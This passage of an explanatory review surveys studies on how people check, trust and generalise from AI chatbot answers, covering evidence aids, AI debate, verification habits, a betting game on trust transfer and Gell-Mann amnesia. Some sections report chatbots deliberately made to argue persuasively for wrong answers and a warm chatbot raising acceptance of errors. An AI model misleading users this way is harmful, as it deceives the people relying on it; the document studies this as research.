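Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The workers could search the web but had not been selected for fact-checking skill. Overall, an AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time and the workers 75%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right only about 60% of the time, and the workers alone were more accurate than it was. The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output.

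Workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected passages, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time on these difficult sentences, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when that verdict was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without). Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

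Source passages also worked well as an aid to checking answers in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Participants checked answers, 30% of them wrong, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. With the three most relevant paragraphs, they judged the answers faster than people who had the whole article, and about as accurately. With an AI-written explanation instead, they were also fast but missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify whatever answer it received, which an ordinary chatbot might not do so readily. For complex answers, the whole article may still be better.

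Explanations can help, however. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people who saw an AI's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its prediction. Those who saw the explanation also recovered from more of the AI's errors, though still from fewer than half. LSAT questions test reasoning and reading, so everything needed to check the explanation is in the question. A reader who has an explanation of an article but not the article itself has nothing to check it against. This may be why explanations helped in this study and hurt in the other. If so, they will be least useful to people who lack the relevant knowledge.

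Another approach is to have two AIs argue opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 non-experts. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, chosen regardless of whether it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and people became more confident.

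This is a real improvement on a poor start. Participants began below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Judging by the percentages, 92 people read the debates and 80 heard from the single adviser. With groups that small, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance or than the other group's 48.8%. The single adviser was also wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot, so the comparison makes listening to one AI look worse than it usually is.

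Combining several people's judgements after the debate worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. By then, confidence had become a useful guide to accuracy. Participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Discussing the question with other people brought no further improvement.

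Jain and colleagues also showed workers two opposing arguments, which neither helped nor hurt. Their workers could search the web, so they may have needed the arguments less. The two studies also used different material, and neither shows that debate would help with the kind of specialised question that GPQA's scientists failed to answer.

Better models may not make checking easier. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates whether an AI's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then used AI raters to compare seven models on mathematics and factual questions. The most accurate models tended to give the least helpful justifications, mainly because the raters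 found those models' wrong answers harder to recognise. People may judge differently from AI raters, but users of a stronger model could meet fewer errors and catch a smaller share of them.

Practice changed which aids were useful. By a later round of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, the workers' unaided accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%. The selected evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the workers less accurate overall. They had become better at checking facts on many subjects without training in any of them, so part of the skill seems to be general. GPQA's scientists presumably had plenty of this general skill, but it was not enough for questions that demanded deep knowledge.

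## How people decide whether to check an answer they cannot judge

The workers and freelancers in those experiments had agreed to check AI answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has to decide whether to check at all, usually without knowing enough to tell which answers need checking.

### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how 199 people decided whether to check a chatbot's answers. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions and saw the chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was wrong on three of the six, chosen at random. Participants could ask it more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

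The questions covered finance, geography, law and biology. Most participants were outside their field, and they rated their familiarity with each topic at about 2 out of 7 on average. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered elephants, the subject of a later and more famous study.

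On each question, a little over 60% of participants opened at least one other page. Many participants did the same thing on every question. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, and 63 never did. If each participant had had an independent 55% chance of opening one on each question, only about six would have done so every time and about two never.

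Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Someone who knows nothing about mirror tests has no reason to doubt "elephants" more than "dolphins". If a person can't tell which answers are doubtful, and all of them matter equally, checking either everything or nothing is fairly reasonable.

Yazan and colleagues count some of the people who checked constantly as under-reliant. This seems harsh, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and a person who checks a correct answer may still accept it.

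Trust was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites and less likely to consult another AI. They were more likely to question the same chatbot further, which is a poor way to check its answer. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the last question. By then, people who checked might already have caught the chatbot's mistakes, so checking may have lowered their trust.

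Participants were also more likely to open ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but again they gave that rating afterwards. Familiarity with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did not predict checking. However, participants who were more familiar with these terms gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, so people who know more about AI may make better use of what they find.

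When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to check an answer, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, often when it sounded wrong. Only 54 opened ordinary websites for some questions but not others. People may believe they check more selectively than they do, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because some people may have checked with another AI instead.

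Checking is probably less common in everyday life than in the study. Most people dropped out after learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed had a search button on every page. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes, which will have removed some of the people least inclined to check.

### Whether checking helped

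People who opened more ordinary websites did not get more questions right. Trained evaluators had a similar problem when they became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. In this study, the design made the problem likely, because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer they found in search results for each question. Someone who looked up mirror tests could easily have found support for elephants as the answer. Difficult questions may also have led people to open more pages and make more mistakes. So the result doesn't show that searching the web is useless for ordinary questions.

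People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI tool against another. Their own analysis gives this advice little support, because participants were no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual. People who habitually consult several chatbots may simply be better at this sort of task.

### A friendlier chatbot

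Participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on agreement with right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people slightly more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

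Even that is uncertain, because when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, warmth had no statistically significant effect on agreement and did not detectably reduce accuracy. Participants also saw only a modest difference between the chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

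### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Someone who can't judge what an answer says can still notice how long it is, whether it cites sources and whether it contradicts itself. These cues stand in for knowledge of the subject. A cue helps only if it is more common, or less common, in right answers than in wrong ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several cues on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions after seeing answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of which were correct. Some answers appeared alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers chose factual questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

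| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted more of its wrong answers than its right ones. The choice of questions probably explains this, since the right answers were surprising and the wrong ones often matched what people already believed.

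Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was small, but Kim and colleagues found no sign that explanations affected the two kinds of answer differently. On average, participants rated the quality of explanations for right and wrong answers the same, at 5.5 out of 7. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it explained the answer.

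Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though participants still did little better than guessing. Here too, some people always checked and many never did. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no links and 45 opened at least one every time Theta offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still accepted its answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. Those who saw links but opened none accepted it 76% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

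Some participants also treated missing sources as a warning, and 29 said they had gone against Theta for that reason. In this experiment, Theta was right equally often with and without sources, so missing sources did not help participants identify wrong answers.

Contradictions were a better cue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, but none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader needs only arithmetic to see that something is wrong. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

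This comparison is weaker than the others because it rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to defend the wrong answers, which may have made contradictions more likely than in ordinary mistakes. Even so, nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent, so the absence of a contradiction is little reason to trust an answer, although spotting one can still be informative.

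### Length and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. The questions ranged from school and professional exams to trivia, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. They could see the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct.

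Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate. Participants may have taken length as a sign of effort or knowledge, as people sometimes do with human explanations, but a model can produce a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as a short one.

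The overestimation depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high without being especially gullible. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which the researchers varied separately.

They also varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. When the wording matched the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even people who know nothing about a subject can therefore make some use of a cue that contains information about accuracy.

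### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who admit that they don't know something have a reason to look it up. In the experiments where the AI advice was wrong by design, people almost stopped admitting it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because little has been written about such details online and a language model's answer was likely to be made up.

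| Share of questions on which people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with pre-recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice displayed automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Advice displayed automatically, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for an incorrect one, and lost nothing if they declined. With money at stake, people asked for advice slightly less often (in one experiment, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). They also answered more accurately when they had AI.

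The advice must have led some participants to give up answers that they would otherwise have got right. With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, although one would normally expect advice that conflicts with a person's own hunch to lower it.

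Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, so the experiments cannot show directly that AI discouraged checking. They also did not test whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

### Confidence in AI and in oneself

In experiments with film trivia, little depends on the answer. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, instead surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, they asked whether the person had thought critically, which included setting clear goals, refining prompts and checking the output against other sources or their own expertise.

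People who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. People are likely to be less sure of themselves outside their field, so if the same pattern holds there, they will scrutinise AI less in the areas where they are least able to notice its errors.

But the survey is correlational, and other explanations are plausible. A routine task may both give people confidence in AI and need little critical thinking. People who think highly of their own abilities may also think highly of how carefully they work. The answers were all self-reported, so people may have checked more or less than they said.

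Respondents also said that it was harder to improve AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects. Those who were more confident in their own skills tended to say that critical thinking took more effort with AI, particularly when they evaluated and applied its answers, perhaps because they noticed more that needed attention.

### Answers that people can test

People can sometimes check whether an answer is right without understanding the subject. Someone who has never studied programming can paste a chatbot's code into a web page and see whether the menu opens, so the answer is *checkable* for that person. A lawyer who asks about a drug dose has no safe way to try it out. They can consult a reference work, but must then decide whether it covers the patient's case. A pharmacist may be able to check the same answer, so checkability depends on the user as well as the task.

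Students described something like this distinction in *Evaluating Machine Expertise* (Chen and Leitch, 2025), a study of 14 master's students in human-computer interaction. One trusted Anthropic's chatbot Claude with code because "you can see that it works", but did not trust it to explain difficult academic texts. Others with backgrounds in management or art happily left coding to AI, although they were not strong coders.

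These interviews suggest that people's trust in a chatbot depends partly on whether they can test its answers, not only on how unfamiliar the subject is. The student struggling with an academic text did not welcome Claude's explanation, even though the material was unfamiliar. The evidence is limited because the group was small and the clearest statement came from one student.

The interviews also suggest that people may rely less on AI in their own field because they want to do the work themselves, not only because they can spot its errors. Students with artistic backgrounds kept creative work for themselves because they enjoyed it and wanted to call it their own. A programmer wanted to know they could solve a problem alone before using AI, and called this "kind of an ego thing". Someone who uses AI freely outside their field and sparingly within it may therefore do so regardless of how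 accurate they think it is.

Code that runs can still be wrong, as in the BCG coding task, so a test can falsely reassure a user who doesn't know what to test.

Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, followed 211 undergraduates through seven assignments, so they could compare how the same group checked AI output on different tasks. These are the shares of AI users who reported each kind of check on three of the assignments:

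| Assignment | Ran tests | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 87.8% | (not the highest or lowest) |
| Machine learning | 30.6% | 47.1% |
| Human-computer interaction | 27.5% | 56.0% |

Web searches were least common on the databases assignment, at 32.5%, and most common on the human-computer interaction assignment, with algorithms in between. The students seem to have chosen checks to suit the task. They could run an algorithm on examples but could not test a report on how easy a product is to use that way, so more of them looked for outside information for the report. Between 71% and 82% also reasoned through the output themselves, with no clear difference between assignments. No more than 8% on any assignment said they had not checked at all.

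These figures probably overstate how often students in general check AI output, because they come from students' own reports in a course that taught them to check it, and the algorithms assignment required them to write tests anyway. Whether students can check an answer also doesn't fully explain whether they do. In the machine-learning assignment, students trained a program to recognise spam and could have tested it on new messages, yet fewer than a third of the AI users reported running tests.

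### Trust by topic

If people simply trusted chatbots more on subjects they knew less about, surveys should find large differences in trust between everyday and specialised topics. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked each about two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots' information at least somewhat |
|---|---|
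| Public services | 70.8% |
| Climate change | 69.8% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% |
| Health | 66.9% |
| Elections | 63.0% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% |

Levels of trust in chatbots on five of the topics were within eight percentage points of each other. Most people probably know more about their own health than about the law, but respondents trusted chatbots about equally on both. They generally trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. Enock and Margetts point out that people may still use a chatbot because it is easier to reach. People who used chatbots at least weekly had roughly three to four and a half times the odds of trusting them on each topic, but the survey can't show whether using chatbots led people to trust them or the reverse.

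The low figure for relationships may fit Crichton's pattern, since people know their own relationships better than any chatbot does. They may also think that such advice calls for human sympathy, or that there is no correct answer to look up. Enock and Margetts did not measure how much respondents knew about any topic, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

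## A betting game on whether distrust spreads from one subject to another

The British survey compared people's trust in chatbots across topics, so it can't show whether a bad answer on one topic changes their trust on another. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). After a question-answering system made five confident errors, players bet less for the rest of the session. When the errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets on the other subject fell too, by a little over half as much.

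### Ten cents on every answer

The researchers recruited players online. The players thought they were evaluating a real system, but it was a simulation, so the researchers could control when it was wrong and how confident it seemed. Each player saw 60 questions one at a time, with the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged the answer right or wrong, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right and how much they had won or lost. The game took just under seven minutes on average.

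In the *calibrated* condition, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence score was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so the score was a useful guide. A player who accepted every answer with a score of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The control group, who saw only calibrated answers, judged about 92% correctly in the later part of the game, so they had learned to use the score about as well as anyone could.

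In the *confidently wrong* condition, players saw ten calibrated answers, then five wrong ones with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more calibrated answers. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements correct after question 40 |
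|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

After question 40, players who had seen five errors still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group, even though they had since seen at least 25 calibrated answers. By then they could again use the confidence score to judge answers almost as well as the control group, but they were less willing to bet on it. A single error had no clear effect, which is consistent with other research showing that most single answers don't change beliefs about other questions.

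This caution reduced players' earnings to about 4.0 cents per question after five confident errors, compared with 5.2 in the control group. A correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so a player who judged 90% of answers correctly would have earned the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents every time. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

The bets are a slightly odd measure of trust because players were betting on their own judgement. Someone who bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong distrusted the answer but strongly trusted the low confidence score beside it. The lasting drop therefore seems to reflect distrust of the system's confidence scores. Ordinary chatbot users usually don't see such scores, though an assured tone may affect them in a similar way.

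### From maths to trivia and back

In the transfer test, 62 players saw a mix of maths and trivia questions, each labelled by subject. Half saw the confident errors only in maths, and the other half saw them only in trivia.

| | Subject with the errors | Other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Average bet | 5.0 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Estimated change after the errors | −0.94 cents | −0.53 cents |

The drop on the other subject was 56% of the drop on the subject with the errors. Both drops were statistically significant, as was the gap between the average bets. Players seem to have lost some trust in the whole system, but more in its answers on the subject where the errors occurred.

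The estimated changes come from an *interrupted time series*, a method that compares each player's bets after the errors with the course they had been following before. In simplified form, the model is:

bet on question *t* = starting level + (trend × *t*) + step (only if *t* is above 15) + noise

The model includes a trend because bets tend to rise as players learn the game. Suppose a player starts by betting 6 cents and the trend is 0.02 cents per question. Without any errors, the model would predict a bet of 6.8 cents on question 40. If the player bets 5.4 cents instead, the step is −1.4 cents, the same as the estimate from the main experiment with five errors. Subtracting the later bet from the first would give a drop of only 0.6 cents. The full model also accounts for people's tendency to bet amounts similar to their last few bets. It compares players with themselves, so a player's natural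 caution doesn't count as distrust.

The method can't separate the effect of the errors from that of anything else that changed at the same moment, and the players also lost money. Five confident errors could cost someone 50 cents, and a person who has just lost money may bet less on anything. Some of the 0.53-cent drop may therefore be general caution rather than distrust of the system. A comparison group that lost the same amount through bad luck would have helped to separate the two. The gap between the subjects is harder to explain by general caution, because the same players, with the same losses, bet on both.

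"A little over half" is also a rough figure. Only 31 people played each version, and few questions in each subject came before the errors, so the model estimated the earlier trend in each player's bets from little data.

### Why this may not settle the matter

After errors in maths, players' bets on trivia fell, but by less than their bets on maths. Crichton's newspaper reader would have kept betting the same amount on trivia, while someone following the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" would have lowered both bets equally. The game is better evidence against complete amnesia than the newspaper surveys because the researchers controlled when the errors appeared.

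But players could not use expertise in this game. Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real questions, and players looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers then had ChatGPT write fake questions that seemed answerable but lacked a key piece of information, and removed any that an expert might have been able to answer. As a result, players could not spot an error without being told, whatever their field.

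The players learned only that an answer was wrong, but experts who find an error themselves also learn what kind of error it is. A lawyer who finds a made-up court case in a ChatGPT answer may conclude that the chatbot makes things up in general and become warier of its medical answers. If the answer only leaves out a recent change in the law, the lawyer may see no reason to doubt the chatbot about medicine. Experts' distrust might therefore spread more or less widely across subjects, depending on which errors they find.

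Crichton's reader forgets an error on turning the page, but the players had only a few minutes to forget one, and maths and trivia questions were mixed together throughout. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might weaken trust or mistrust. A lawyer who catches an error on Monday and asks about a drug on Friday might have forgotten the error by then.

The effect of the labels is less clear. They may have helped players keep the two subjects apart, in which case distrust would spread further in an ordinary conversation, where a question about a dismissed employee can involve both law and medicine. But two kinds of quiz question on the same screen may have felt like a single task, which would have made distrust spread more easily in the game than it does between law and medicine.

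### Similar tasks and different ones

Before chatbots, researchers had asked whether people judge the parts of a machine separately. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with *component-specific* trust loses faith only in the cruise control, while one with *system-wide* trust also starts to doubt the car's other automated features. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people flew a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The participants seem to have formed one overall impression of reliability and applied it to both aids.

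A study of robots suggests that the spread depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Soh, Xie and colleagues tested 32 people with a real household robot, which picked up objects or found its way around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked or dealt with junctions and roundabouts.

Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of them, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated the three again. After the household demonstrations, trust in a task differed from trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if both were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they were in different categories. With both machines, ratings also changed more for tasks in the same category as those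 participants had watched. One participant distrusted the robot because the new task was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

These results fit the betting game, in which trust fell most in the subject with the errors. They don't show that trust moves in proportion to similarity, because Soh and colleagues compared only tasks in the same category with tasks in a different one. The evidence that trust transferred between categories at all is also weaker than it looks. The researchers measured how much each rating changed, whether up or down, and found an average change above zero. But people who rate the same thing twice rarely give the same rating, so the average would be above zero even if no trust had transferred.

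Trust also spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people watched the car succeed, their trust in an easier task ended up 1.25 points from their trust in the task they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder one. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but that result was less certain. If the same is true of chatbots, an accountant's distrust after a chatbot gets an obscure tax relief wrong may not extend to easy questions about cooking.

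### One assistant, three unrelated tasks

The closest recent follow-up to the betting game is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju. They gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

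People's ratings of the assistant partly carried over from one task to the next. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a rating about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. The tasks came in separate blocks, so ratings carried over despite a clear change of subject, which the betting game did not test.

Some of this link may exist because optimists rate the assistant highly on everything. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better test, because the tasks came in random order. When Biswas and colleagues left the earlier ratings out of the analysis, that accuracy predicted people's starting beliefs about the next task, so some of the carry-over was probably a response to what people had seen.

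Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since a system that often gets grammar wrong may well be poor overall. In this experiment, though, the carry-over did mislead people, because anyone who had just seen the assistant fail at grammar was about to use it for a task it did better.

Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate also let it make more decisions, even when the researchers controlled for people's confidence in themselves. Distrust that spreads to a new task may therefore change what people do there as well as what they say. This would matter most when the user is less accurate than the chatbot, as in the example with 100 answers.

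### When nobody reveals the right answer

In both of these simulations, people learned the truth after every answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues withheld this feedback from some participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which used real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

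The researchers ran this with two kinds of final question. In one version, it was a question about which the student had been unsure. In the other, the student had been confident and correct, so the chatbot was always arguing for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students who gave the chatbot's answer after the last conversation:

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
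|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong, but the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how much students without feedback relied on it. Students without feedback said that the always-wrong chatbot had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but when they were unsure, they accepted either chatbot's final answer equally often. A change in trust, such as a lower bet, may therefore be larger than the change in reliance.

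Jones and colleagues did not test whether distrust spreads from one subject to another. Their results also don't mean that experts learn nothing from a chatbot's errors when nobody points them out, because the students had been right on only about half of the original questions, which is no better than guessing. A lawyer can often tell unaided that a legal answer is wrong. Distrust should therefore spread mainly from a person's own field to others, since people will often miss errors outside their field.

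The same study suggests that distrust may protect people less from a chatbot than the betting game implies, because a chatbot can argue for its answers, while the game's system only stated them. Some students saw a one-line answer instead of having a conversation. On the final question, which students had answered confidently and correctly, the one-line answer persuaded 17% of them and the conversation persuaded 42%. Ordinary chatbots should be less persuasive when they are wrong, though, because the researchers had instructed this one to argue for the wrong answer as effectively as it could.

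### Signs from ordinary chatbot use

No published experiment appears to have used a live chatbot and unlabelled subject areas to repeat the test of whether distrust spreads. Smaller studies of people using real systems have found mixed, tentative evidence.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) examines chatbot advice on computer security. In the pilot, people who found that the chatbot had given them wrong directions through the Windows menus trusted it less in general. A layperson can see that a menu item is missing, and catching that error seems to have made people doubt advice that was harder to judge. In the main study, however, trust rose and fell from task to task, with no sign that the order of the tasks mattered. One participant mistakenly followed the chatbot's correct directions in the wrong application and lost all trust in it.

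Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest, at 3.1 out of 5, when the agent sent an email to a professor, and the students strongly wanted it to ask permission first. The researchers conclude that people set their trust task by task. But the students may have worried about an email they couldn't take back, whatever they thought of the agent's competence. Even if trust varies by task, one bad failure could still lower it on every task. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't test this.

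In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experiences with language models' *hallucinations*, or made-up information, had left their trust unchanged. Another 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one, though some of these seem to have first heard of the problem from an example in the survey. The figures cover trust in general, so they don't show whether people who lost trust did so on every subject. One participant wrote that they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. This stated policy is the reverse of Gell-Mann amnesia, but the researchers did not observe whether the participant followed it.

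## What people infer about a chatbot's other abilities from one answer

In the main version of the betting game, players saw five confident errors in quick succession. A lawyer who catches a chatbot misstating the law may have seen only one error, and must decide what it implies about the chatbot's advice on a drug. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured what people conclude from a single answer, and found that they usually conclude nothing about the chatbot's answer to an unrelated question.

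### From one answer to the next question

Each participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

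They call the way people go from one answer to expectations about others the *human generalization function*. Suppose a person sees how model *f* answered question *x′*. The function gives that person's belief, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), that the same model will answer question *x* correctly. The change in belief is:

Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

The last term is the person's belief before seeing any answer. If someone gives the model an 80% chance of answering a contract law question correctly, then lowers the estimate to 70% after seeing it fail a chemistry question, their belief has changed by −10 percentage points.

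In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict which pairs would, and mostly used the pairs it selected in the later rounds. The full set of judgements therefore contains many more changes than random pairs would have produced.

The program's predictions were fairly good, so people seem to generalise in consistent ways. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. A right answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to change beliefs about advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

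Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, the program estimated the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures are probably too high, because the program learned from pairs chosen to produce changes. They also describe how often beliefs change, not how much.

The lack of change resembles Gell-Mann amnesia, though the participants gave their second estimate immediately and had no time to forget anything. Crichton's newspaper reader may likewise remember the bad article but see no connection between it and the report on a distant country. However, the participants had not caught the errors through their own expertise, and errors may make a stronger impression on people who find them themselves.

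### How a better model can lead to worse results

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show why these inferences matter. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can answer every arithmetic question and questions on multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is better because it can answer everything the first can and more.

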